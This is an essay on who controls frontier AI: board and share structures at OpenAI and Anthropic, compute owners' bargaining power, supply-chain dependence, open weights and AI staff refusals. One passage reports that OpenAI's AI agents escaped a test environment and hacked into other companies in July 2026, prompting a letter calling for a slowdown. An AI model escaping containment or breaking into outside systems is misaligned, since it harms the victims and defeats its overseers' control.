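On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, which had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and to anyone who wanted to leave with him, and most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Altman returned as chief executive on 22 November.

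Grossman and Hart's theory explains how the board could dismiss Altman without asking OpenAI's largest investor, since no contract had given that right to anyone else. It explains his return five days later less well, because the board still had the same legal rights. Rajan and Zingales's theory explains the return better. OpenAI's critical resources included its researchers and the Microsoft data centres they used, and the board could not make the researchers stay. Microsoft's job offer also made it easier for staff to leave, because they would otherwise have had to find another employer with enough chips for their work.

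Rikap reads the episode as confirmation that OpenAI had been a "satellite" of Microsoft since 2019, but this goes too far, because Microsoft could not prevent Altman's dismissal. It is also uncertain how much Microsoft contributed to his return. By Dahl's test, that depends on how likely Altman would have been to return if Microsoft had offered nothing. The staff and Microsoft acted within the same few days, so their effects are hard to separate.

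In October 2025 OpenAI's commercial business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, retained control, and Microsoft held about 27% immediately afterwards, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the foundation's stake at 26% and notes that the foundation, not Microsoft, appoints the board. Microsoft therefore had a larger stake than the foundation but less say in who runs the company.

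Microsoft's and the foundation's stakes have probably both shrunk since. SmartAsset reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If all of it bought new shares, the new investors received about 14% of the company. If Microsoft and the foundation bought none of these shares, their stakes fell to around 23% and 22%. The draft prospectus that OpenAI submitted to the US securities regulator in June 2026 was confidential, so outsiders could not use it to check these figures.

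The foundation's right to income has produced little cash so far. At the end of 2025 it held OpenAI shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to more shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year. To spend much of this wealth, it would have to sell shares or borrow against them, unless OpenAI began paying large dividends.

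### Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest but doesn't make them answerable to anyone outside the company. Anthropic therefore set up a trust of five people with no financial interest in the company and gave the trust the right to elect some of the directors.

The company's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that companies file before selling shares to the public, sets out five classes:

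- Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each.
- Class N shares have the same economic rights as Class A but normally no vote, and belong mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google.
- A single Class F share has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. It belongs to a company that the seven founders set up.
- Class T shares let the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, and also have no claim on profits.
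- Class E shares, for employees other than the founders, have votes on a few matters only.

Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.7%, according to an amended filing reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. They invested largely through notes that convert into shares, at either about $2.09 or $5.05 a share depending on the year, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83. If Amazon converted all its notes, it would own about 23.8%, but it declined to waive a cap on its ownership. Neither company can vote with these shares, but if either sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, they become Class A shares and the buyer can vote.

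The seven founders' shares add up to a smaller stake than Amazon's. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists around 240 million shares for each founder after the sale, including options, or roughly 13% of the company for all seven. Each founder's shares carry 1.6% of the votes, but if all seven vote the same way, they have about 61% with the Class F share included. Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, according to people familiar with the plans cited in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

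The seven founders each have one vote on how to cast the Class F share, and a majority normally decides, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Four founders who agree can therefore decide most questions that go to shareholders. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of the Class A holders. Selling more Class A shares to the public does not dilute the Class F share, because its voting weight adjusts to stay at 50.1%.

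The trust has more say over the board. It elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, and it does not set strategy. But it could replace its four directors with people who would dismiss him. If the trustees decide by simple majority, the smallest group able to remove him would be seven people, three trustees and four directors, and no shareholder would need to vote.

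Other people can change the rules under which the trust operates. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says that the original design let a supermajority of stockholders check the trustees, with the required supermajority growing over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the new filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the trust could remove a chief executive who had lost the support of his colleagues, but would probably fail against founders and staff who agreed with each other. Such a failure would resemble what happened at OpenAI in 2023, except that Anthropic's staff would have formal votes as well as the option of leaving.

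If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment, Libnanews reports. The Class A holders then decide general matters, while the trust keeps its right to elect most of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors will from then on serve staggered three-year terms, which slows any attempt to replace the whole board.

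Anthropic's founders can outvote every other shareholder, but none of these votes gives the company ownership of the chips it uses or frees it from having to pay for computing. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure, against $132 billion of cash and short-term investments on 30 September. About $70 billion of the commitments falls due within twelve months. Amazon and Google are among its suppliers, so some of the money they invested in Anthropic returns to them as payment for computing.

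Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it a small reason to treat Anthropic gently when they negotiate. If Amazon charges Anthropic one dollar more for computing and Anthropic's value falls by the same amount, Amazon loses 14.7 cents as a shareholder and keeps a net gain of about 85 cents. Anthropic gets more protection from being able to move work to other suppliers. It already uses Amazon's Trainium chips in Indiana and Nvidia's chips in Memphis, which should give it better alternatives than a lab tied to one provider. Purchase commitments reduce this freedom, since a customer that has promised to pay for capacity saves nothing by leaving it unused.

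### Companies that founders control

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, use an older legal device, a class of shares with ten votes each. If every other share has one vote, the holders of the ten-vote class need only about 9.1% of all shares to outvote everyone else. Issuing shares without votes lowers that threshold further. Rikap notes that Google's founders had 51.5% of the votes in Alphabet at the end of 2023. They owned 86.5% of the ten-vote class, which made up 6.99% of all shares, so they held this majority with about 6% of all shares.

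Mark Zuckerberg has more voting power at Meta than Anthropic's founders have through their Class F share, and he can use it without anyone else's agreement. According to Meta's 2025 proxy statement, he held almost all of the ten-vote shares. These made up about 13.6% of the company's stock but carried roughly 61% of the votes, so he could choose the whole board on his own. Meta also owns most of the hardware that its AI developers use, so no outside provider can take that hardware away.

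Elon Musk controls SpaceX. Before its merger with xAI, SpaceX told the US communications regulator that Musk held about 42% of its equity and 79% of the votes. The merger and SpaceX's sale of shares to the public in June 2026 will have changed these figures. The sale raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Lichtenberg groups the three companies together in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), but only Anthropic has a separate trust that elects most of the board.

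The table uses the latest figures for each company. Those for Meta and SpaceX date from before the end of 2026 and may have changed.

| Holder | Share of the company | Votes and rights over the board |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in OpenAI | 27% in October 2025, perhaps 23% now | Does not appoint the board |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% after the restructuring, perhaps 22% now | Appoints the board |
| Amazon, in Anthropic | 14.7% | No general vote |
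| Google, in Anthropic | 13.7% | No general vote |
| Anthropic's seven founders | About 13% together | 50.1% through one share, about 11% through their own |
| Anthropic's trust | None | Elects four of seven directors |
| Mark Zuckerberg, in Meta | About 13.6% (2025) | About 61% (2025) |
| Elon Musk, in SpaceX | About 42% (before the merger with xAI) | About 79% (before the merger with xAI) |

Berle and Means expected control to pass to managers because shareholders were too scattered to resist them. At Meta and SpaceX the manager also holds the most votes, so he would keep control even if all the other shareholders organised against him. Investors bought the shares knowing this, and can sell if they dislike what he does. A falling share price would make him poorer and make it harder for the company to raise money, but it would not remove him.

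Musk's votes also don't let him cancel SpaceX's contracts. He can use them to choose the company's directors, who can decide whether to build another data centre or whom to rent it to. But the directors have no general right to put xAI's models on the Memphis chips while Anthropic's lease runs.

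## When owning compute or models gives power over others

Anthropic and SpaceX depend on each other. SpaceX could lose up to $15 billion a year in rent if Anthropic left Memphis, and Anthropic would have to find other chips for its work if SpaceX ended the lease. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) builds a general theory of power on this kind of mutual dependence.

Emerson's rule is that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much it wants something that A can give or withhold, and falls with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere. The difficulty of switching also matters, so a rival data centre is a poor alternative for a lab that would need six months to move there. Emerson left it to research to settle exactly how need and alternatives combine.

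Calling a company powerful means little without saying over whom. Nvidia may be able to dictate terms to a small cloud company while depending on TSMC to make its chips. Two companies can also have much power over each other. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 10, a lab depends on its cloud provider at 9 and the provider depends on the lab at 8. The provider has an advantage of only 1, but each side could force large concessions from the other. If the ratings were 2 and 1, the advantage would be the same, but either side could easily walk away.

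Emerson held that unequal relationships are unstable because the stronger side is tempted to use its power, and the weaker side then looks for ways to reduce that power. A lab that depends too much on one cloud provider could get by with less compute or find other providers. It could make itself more valuable to the provider, for instance by building a model that the provider's customers want. It could also join with other labs to bargain as a group, leaving the provider with fewer alternatives. Emerson distinguishes these responses from getting used to the other side's demands. A start-up that redesigns its product to suit one provider's terms will find those terms easier to live with but remain just as dependent on the provider.

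### What scarcity is worth

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, quantifies this. It divides the proceeds of a joint project according to what each participant adds. If the participants joined one at a time, each would add some amount to the value of the group already there. A participant's Shapley value is the average of these amounts over every possible order of joining.

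Suppose a project worth 100 needs one compute owner and one lab, and they join one at a time. The first to join adds nothing, because neither can do the project alone, and the second adds 100. Each joins second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 50 on average.

Now suppose a second, equally good lab appears, and the project still needs only one. The three participants can arrive in six orders. The owner arrives first in two of them and adds nothing. In the other four, at least one lab has already arrived, so the owner adds 100. The owner's average is 400/6, or about 67. Each lab adds 100 only if it arrives second, directly after the owner, which happens in one order out of six, so each lab gets 100/6, or about 17.

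| Participants | Each compute owner | Each lab | All owners together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, one lab | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One owner, two labs | 67 | 17 | 67 |
| Two owners, one lab | 17 | 67 | 33 |
| Two owners, two labs | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The owner has the same chips in every row, but the number of others that could take its place changes. If the two owners in the last row merged, their combined share would rise from 50 to 67 without any new chips, and the two labs' combined share would fall from 50 to 33. If the labs then merged too, each side would again get 50.

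The Shapley value probably overstates the labs' share when two of them face one owner. In an open auction, the labs would bid against each other until the owner kept nearly all of the 100. The table also assumes there is only one project. If two owners and two labs could carry out two separate projects worth 100 each, all four would get 50, and the extra lab would no longer compete for the same chips.

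### From owning compute to having power

The argument that owners of compute have power over everyone else needs five premises:

1. Frontier AI requires vast amounts of compute.
2. Few companies own that much.
3. Those who lack it have no near substitute.
4. The owners can refuse them access.
5. A refusal, or the threat of one, changes what others do.

*Concentrating Intelligence*, by the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024), offers the best support for the claim that frontier AI will stay expensive and in few hands. They report that leading labs increased the compute used for their largest models about fourfold every year over some fifteen years, and that spending on it roughly tripled each year. A developer pays for training only once, and adapting the model to a new use costs much less. If training costs $1 billion, that is $100 per customer with 10 million customers and $10 with 100 million.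 The same model can also check code and plan holidays, so its developer can spread the cost over many industries.

As training becomes more expensive, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. Suppose customers pay $100 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each developer must spend $20 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support five developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples every year while the market doubles, there is room for three developers after the first year and two after the second. If the market also triples, there is still room for five. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether costs or revenues will grow faster.

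They compare this with the rise of digital platforms, where many companies lost money for years until one or two survived and began to charge monopoly prices. Platforms also benefited from network effects, since each new member made a social network more useful to the others, while a chatbot user gains little when a stranger joins. But an AI lab with a better model can use it to help build the next one and so may pull further ahead, a feedback loop that platforms lacked.

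Yet competition among models was fierce when Korinek and Vipra were writing. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead. By November 2024, sixteen labs had models that scored above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers. The top place had changed hands several times that year. OpenAI's best model then led Google's by 37 points, which means users would prefer its answer about 55% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months. Many observers thought the leading labs were charging barely enough to cover the cost of running their models.

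These figures are two years old, but they show that a technical lead can disappear quickly and that the first premise is true only of the newest models. Within twenty months, a company content with GPT-4's abilities had sixteen alternatives and needed no supercomputer of its own, though a company that needs the best model available has far fewer alternatives.

xAI's early history fits both sides of the argument. The company had a model in the leaderboard's top three within 17 months of its founding in March 2023. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that newcomers can enter the market if they are willing to spend enough. That is a real limit on the power of the existing labs, but very few people could have paid for it.

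### When customers cannot go elsewhere

Companies with few competitors don't always have much power, because customers may be able to do without what they sell. Akimitsu tries to avoid this problem by defining each stage of the supply chain, such as packaging chips or refining gallium, so narrowly that buyers have few or no ready substitutes. When a source lumps small suppliers together, he also leaves their squared shares out of the index, so the true concentration can only be higher than his index shows.

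He argues that the danger at the early, most concentrated stages is a loss of supply rather than a higher price. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a small percentage rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ times that percentage. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and contains $1 worth of gallium. If gallium becomes ten times as expensive, the chip costs only $9 more to make, but without gallium it can't be made at all.

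This works for minerals but not for high-bandwidth memory, which accounts for most of what the big American chip designers spend on components. A 10% rise in its price adds about 6% to their component costs. Memory makers can therefore hurt their customers by raising prices as well as by cutting off supply.

How long such power lasts depends on how fast others can build an alternative. The price of gallium outside China rose sharply after China began licensing exports and then banned sales to the United States. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing ore and zinc processing could yield five times current production. Western refineries would need extra equipment to recover it. They have had little reason to install any, because producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped production when cheaper Chinese gallium arrived. China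 therefore has great power over gallium buyers for some years, but will have much less after that if somebody pays for the equipment. A second maker of EUV lithography machines would presumably take far longer to appear.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, looked for dependence directly by mapping which organisations supply, fund and work with each other. They searched for news and company announcements about 36 model developers and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents, which produced a network of 4,520 organisations. When they checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were correct in every respect, one had the wrong status and four had sources they could not check. Ties between companies were most concentrated in compute and hardware, where the concentration index was equivalent to 18 companies with equal shares, compared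 with 28 for models.

A large number of ties is a poor guide to dependence. In this dataset, a press release about a small trial can count as much as a contract worth billions. A company's position in the supply chain is also misleading. Cen and colleagues scored how far upstream each organisation stands by comparing how much it supplies with how much it receives. TSMC came first, but smaller infrastructure companies such as Crusoe and GMI Cloud were close behind, even though their customers can presumably go elsewhere and TSMC's mostly can't.

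The researchers also conclude that concentration is rising, but their figures are mixed. Between late 2022 and mid-2026, the share of ties held by the top tenth of companies grew overall, but so did the equivalent number of equal companies, which means that concentration fell by that measure. Both can happen when many small companies join. If two companies have half of a market each, and later four have 20% each while twenty tiny ones share the rest, the market has become more unequal, but the largest companies have smaller shares and customers can choose between four big suppliers instead of two.

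### What open models leave closed

Using open-weight models is the most obvious way to avoid depending on a model's owner. If a hospital downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers, the developer can't raise the price or withdraw the copy. According to Akimitsu, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity in July 2026 among OpenRouter's customers, who switch models easily.

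Akimitsu also cites Widder and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that talk of open models hides how concentrated the computing and infrastructure behind them remain. The hospital still needs chips, and must rent them if it owns too few. It also can't train the next version itself, so if the developer stops publishing weights, the hospital is left with an aging model while its competitors pay for newer ones.

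Open weights therefore weaken the power of model owners much more than that of compute owners. They may even strengthen compute owners, because every organisation that runs a free model needs hardware. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) similarly argues that competing models may all run in the same company's data centres or on the same company's chips, so a customer who changes models may still depend on the same supplier.

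Users also stay with products they could leave. According to Marciniak, a business that moves to another provider has to change its data, its security procedures and the skills of its staff, among other things. Korinek and Vipra reproduce an estimate that OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models, together took 69% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. A year later OpenAI still had far more users and revenue than its rivals, even though their models had nearly caught up. So users can remain dependent on a model that has close technical substitutes, at least until they have had time to move.

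### Refusing access

An owner who refuses access usually gives up income, and may permanently lose the customer to a competitor. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the direct access to its Claude models that it sold to Windsurf, a start-up with a popular coding assistant, after the press reported that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity.

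Windsurf had only a few days' notice. It bought some access to Claude through other providers, stopped including Claude in its free plan, and offered Google's Gemini at a discount. The sale to OpenAI fell through in July. Cognition, another coding company, then bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored access.

Windsurf depended on Anthropic because many programmers specifically wanted Claude. It could stay in business using other models, but its product would not be the same. By Dahl's test, Anthropic had considerable power over what Windsurf could offer its users that summer. It is doubtful that Anthropic had any power over Windsurf's sale, since there is no evidence that OpenAI would have completed the purchase if Windsurf had kept its access to Claude.

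A cloud provider could do more damage, because a lab can't train models without chips. Korinek and Vipra warned in 2024 that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and increasingly its competitor, could use this position to "strangle OpenAI". That did not happen, and by April 2026 the partnership was no longer exclusive and OpenAI was also distributing its models through Google's cloud, according to an article that Cen and colleagues collected.

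OpenAI had found other suppliers, as Emerson would expect of the weaker side. Microsoft's consent is harder to explain by data centre ownership alone, but Microsoft needed OpenAI too. It used OpenAI's models in its own products, and it kept its right to the technology until 2032. Microsoft gave up its position as the only supplier but remained a very large one, as OpenAI promised in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services.

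OpenAI has used investors' demand for a stake in it to limit their other investments. Korinek and Vipra report that in its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI insisted that investors agree not to invest in its rivals. Those who wanted a share of the leading lab had to give up the alternatives, which made them more dependent on its success. A lab that attracted less interest from investors could hardly have asked for this.

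Owners of data can also refuse access. About 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, according to research that Korinek and Vipra cite. Reddit, a discussion site with a vast archive of conversations, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in 2024. One estimate in the articles collected by Cen and colleagues values the deal at around $70 million. Reddit also licenses its data to Google, and it later told other commercial users that they would need a licence.

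Reddit's power over Google is limited because Google's search engine sends readers to Reddit, and fewer readers would leave Reddit with fewer new conversations to sell. In July 2026 Reddit's shares fell 8% amid reports that Google's AI summaries were reducing traffic to websites, and Reddit was reconsidering the benefits of licensing deals. Its licences with Google and OpenAI both expire in 2027. If Reddit refuses to renew them, the two companies will lose new conversations but keep what their models have already learned.

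### Reducing dependence

Competition law is the oldest way for governments to try to give customers more alternatives. In the table above, a merger of the two compute owners reduced the labs' share by a third, so blocking it would have protected them. But authorities can only block a deal that they can treat as a merger. In March 2024 Microsoft paid the start-up Inflection $650 million for a licence and hired most of its staff, including its founders, without buying the company. Amazon and Google made similar deals with other start-ups that year. Korinek and Vipra note that regulators took an interest in the Inflection deal. They would like authorities to have stronger powers to act in advance, because trade secrets can change hands before anyone undoes a merger.

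Splitting a cloud company from its own AI lab would be a more drastic step, and it could raise prices. Suppose a cloud monopoly supplies a lab that is also a monopoly, neither has running costs, and customers buy 100 − P units at a price of P. If the two are one company, it makes the most profit by selling 50 units at a price of 50. If they are separate, the cloud company charges the lab 50 per unit, the lab adds its own profit and charges 75, and customers buy only 25. If several labs compete, however, they can't add much to the 50 they pay, so customers pay about the same as before the split. The cloud company also no longer has its own lab to favour. A split therefore makes more sense where there are already several good labs.

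Competition authorities can do little about the most concentrated stages. As Akimitsu points out, no merger review can create a second company that makes EUV machines, or reach a refinery in another country. Governments would have to pay for new capacity at these stages, and keep paying for as long as an established producer could drive the newcomer out by cutting prices.

Public compute gives researchers an alternative to cloud companies. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) cites the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and Europe's EuroHPC, which pool publicly funded computing and share it. California has begun planning a public cluster called CalCompute. The BigScience collaboration used a public grant of supercomputer time to train an openly licensed language model, which shows that such schemes can produce a working model without a cloud company's permission.

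Public clusters are much less likely to weaken the largest owners' power over businesses. The most expensive government machines known in early 2025 cost less than a tenth as much as Colossus, and a government that buys Nvidia's chips for a public cluster depends on Nvidia like any other customer. The greater benefit may be independent criticism, because a university researcher with enough public compute can test a company's claims without asking it for access. Korinek and Vipra report that the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, partly because companies had the compute.

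Making it easier to switch models reduces a supplier's power over its customers, even without new suppliers. If all AI developers accepted requests in the same format, a business could change models without rewriting its software, and services such as OpenRouter already make this easier for programmers. A common format doesn't help anyone who needs a particular model's abilities, as many of Windsurf's users did.

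Where no alternative is likely to appear, the law can restrict what the owner does with people's dependence. Marciniak thinks the risk to people's rights is greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can get an effective review of them. The first two conditions correspond to need and alternatives in Emerson's account of dependence. The last two are separate from dependence, and a government can correct them without breaking up a company or building a data centre.

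American electricity law forbids utilities to give any customer an undue preference or charge unreasonably different rates. Korinek and Vipra suggest that a similar rule could apply to AI models once much of the economy relies on them. Under such a rule, a developer could still turn away a customer who did not pay, but it probably could not cut off a start-up because one of the developer's competitors was about to buy the start-up.

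## Who directs AI development and who can refuse the work

A model's owner can refuse to serve a start-up. The engineers who build the model also have some power, because they can refuse to work for the owner. If enough engineers refused, the owner would still have its chips and existing weights but would struggle to make anything new.

AI is involved in two kinds of production. Researchers, engineers and data workers make the models, and organizations such as banks and hospitals use them for work that their own staff used to do. The two kinds can change at different speeds. For example, a developer might automate most of its research while hospitals still need as many nurses as before. But whoever directs a model's development also influences how it behaves in banks and hospitals.

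### Owning the tools and directing the work

Karl Marx used the term "means of production" for the things people work on and the tools they work with. A spinner needs cotton and a spindle, while an AI researcher needs chips, data and software, including older models that help write the code for new ones. The "relations of production" are the relationships between people in production: who owns the means of production, who works for whom, and who keeps the product.

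Marx, in *Economic Works of Karl Marx 1861-1864*, compares capital to a throne, since a velvet-covered chair may serve as a throne but nothing in the chair itself makes it one. Likewise, a spindle becomes capital only when its owner uses it to make money from the work of people who have no spindles. A chip that a student uses for her own research is a means of production but not capital in this sense, though it becomes capital if a company buys it and hires her to train models for sale.

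In what Marx calls formal subsumption, an employer takes over work that people already do and leaves the methods alone. A peasant who used to farm for himself becomes a day labourer, with the same tools and skills. The employer now supervises him, owns the crop, and can get more out of him mainly by making him work longer. In real subsumption, the employer reorganises the work by dividing it into specialised tasks, bringing in machines and applying science. Each worker then produces more in an hour, but often only as part of a system that the employer designed.

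Formal subsumption occurs, for example, when a scientist leaves a university for an AI company and continues the same research for a salary. It becomes real subsumption if the company later splits her job between data, training and testing teams and has software run her experiments.

Marx excluded moneylenders from both categories. A lender might advance raw materials and tools to a craftsman and take most of the proceeds as interest, but the craftsman still directed his own work. Similarly, a cloud company that rents chips to an AI developer may take a large part of the developer's income without choosing what the developer trains. By Marx's categories, someone can therefore own the most expensive means of production in AI without directing production.

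### Planning the work and carrying it out

Harry Braverman, an American former coppersmith, extended Marx's account in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that modern managers separate the planning of work from its execution. A skilled machinist used to read a drawing, decide how to cut the metal, and cut it. With numerically controlled machine tools, a programmer in an office could write the cutting instructions, leaving the machinist to load the metal and watch. The company could then pay him less and replace him more easily, because the knowledge of how to make the part had moved to the office.

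The sociologist Michael Burawoy objected that Braverman had left out the workers' own reasons for cooperating. Burawoy spent ten months as a machine operator in a Chicago engine plant and described it in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). The operators turned the bonus system into a game of beating their quotas, which took skill, earned respect and made the shift pass faster. They also accepted the rules that made the plant profitable by playing the game. Managers could get the work done without taking every decision away from the operators.

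Burawoy's account fits AI researchers better than Braverman's does. Researchers have much freedom to choose their experiments, many own shares in their company, and some joined because they believed in its stated mission. All of this makes them less likely to refuse work, although a researcher who joined to make AI safe may refuse if she thinks the company is being reckless.

### Where workers can stop production

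In a 2000 article on class compromise, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished two sources of workers' power. Associational power comes from organising, such as in a union or party. Structural power comes from workers' position in the economy, either because their skills are scarce or because a stoppage at their workplace would halt much other production. (Susan Strange used "structural power" for a different idea.) An engineer with scarce skills may win a pay rise alone, while easily replaced warehouse workers usually have to organise.

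Timothy Mitchell's *Carbon Democracy* (2011) shows how workers can gain power from their place in an industry without owning any of it. By the late nineteenth century, industrial countries depended on coal that travelled from a small number of mines along fixed railway lines to ports and factories. Miners worked underground in small groups, largely out of their managers' sight. Together with railwaymen and dockers, they could cut off a country's energy, and they used this power to win votes, pensions and better working conditions. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for workers in major industries.

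Oil needed fewer workers, and they stayed above ground, where managers could see them. Companies could also send tankers elsewhere if one port closed. Mitchell argues that American planners encouraged western Europe to switch from coal to oil after 1945 partly to weaken the miners.

Owners can also prepare for a stoppage. Before the British miners' strike of 1984, the government built up large stocks of coal at power stations, and the strike failed after a year. An AI developer has something like a stockpile in its existing weights. If its researchers stopped work, customers could keep using the current model as long as somebody kept the service running, but the company's losses would grow each month as competitors released better models.

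### Who decides how a model turns out

Four kinds of decision shape a model before it reaches customers.

| Decision | Who usually takes it | Whose work it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training goals: what the model should be good at | Executives and research leaders | Researchers, and data workers who write or rate examples |
| Rules of conduct: what the model should refuse or disclose | A small team of authors, with executives' approval | Staff who train and test the model against the rules |
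| Release: whether and when customers get the model | The chief executive, with advice from safety staff | Testers, and engineers who run the service |
| Access to weights: who can copy or change them | Executives and security staff | The people who hold the keys |

Very few people write the rules of conduct for AI models. The philosopher Amanda Askell was the main author of the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, gives OpenAI's rules the highest priority, followed by instructions from businesses that build on its models, then instructions from users. Shareholders and customers do not vote on either document.

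Under OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025, an internal group advises the company's leaders on whether to release a model. The leaders decide, but the board can reverse their decision. Anthropic said in 2025 that access to its model weights required authorisation from two people, so either could block it.

The chief executive also has much influence over the pace of development. In November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. In the same post he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. He had also delayed the next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January so that staff could work on security, and they found and fixed over 18,000 issues.

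### What staff have achieved by refusing

The best-known refusal came from Google employees over the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

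The staff changed what Google did, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors. Google later became less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge on weapons.

At OpenAI in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought back Sam Altman. He returned within days, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The employees had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares depended on the company staying intact. The episode shows that staff can defeat a board when the chief executive is on their side, but it gives little evidence of whether they could defeat the chief executive.

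Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided" in early 2026, after Anthropic had rejected the US Department of War's terms for military use of its models. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signatories believed that officials were playing the companies off against each other, and wanted staff at each to know where the others stood. The letter was an attempt to build associational power across rival firms. OpenAI still reached its own agreement with the department. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, resigned over the deal in March, but OpenAI did not withdraw from it.

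Employees of rival AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in CNN, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). A copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324.

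The letter asked the government to act and was not backed by a strike. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. OpenAI also issued a statement of support. Managers could sign because the letter asked for a way to slow everyone down together, without requiring their own company to stop first. That September, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

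Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, after three years working on pretraining there and at OpenAI. He accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Sharma and Monalisa note that researchers still at Anthropic publicly echoed parts of his warning. Within days Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown, and Altman also spoke in favour of slowing down. Coxon probably added to the pressure on them, but the hacking incident had already made Altman pause model training and talk about pacing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Any influence Coxon had came from publicity, since a company with thousands of staff can manage without one researcher.

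### Data workers

The people who write, label and rate training examples are also essential to most models, but companies can replace any one of them. They usually work for contractors, often in another country, so the developer can end a contract without dismissing anyone itself.

In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that Kenyan workers for the contractor Sama had labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI. They took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50. Sama ended the work eight months early, in February 2022, and the workers lost either their jobs or the extra pay they had received for the OpenAI work. In May 2023, more than 150 content moderators and data workers in Nairobi voted to form a union.

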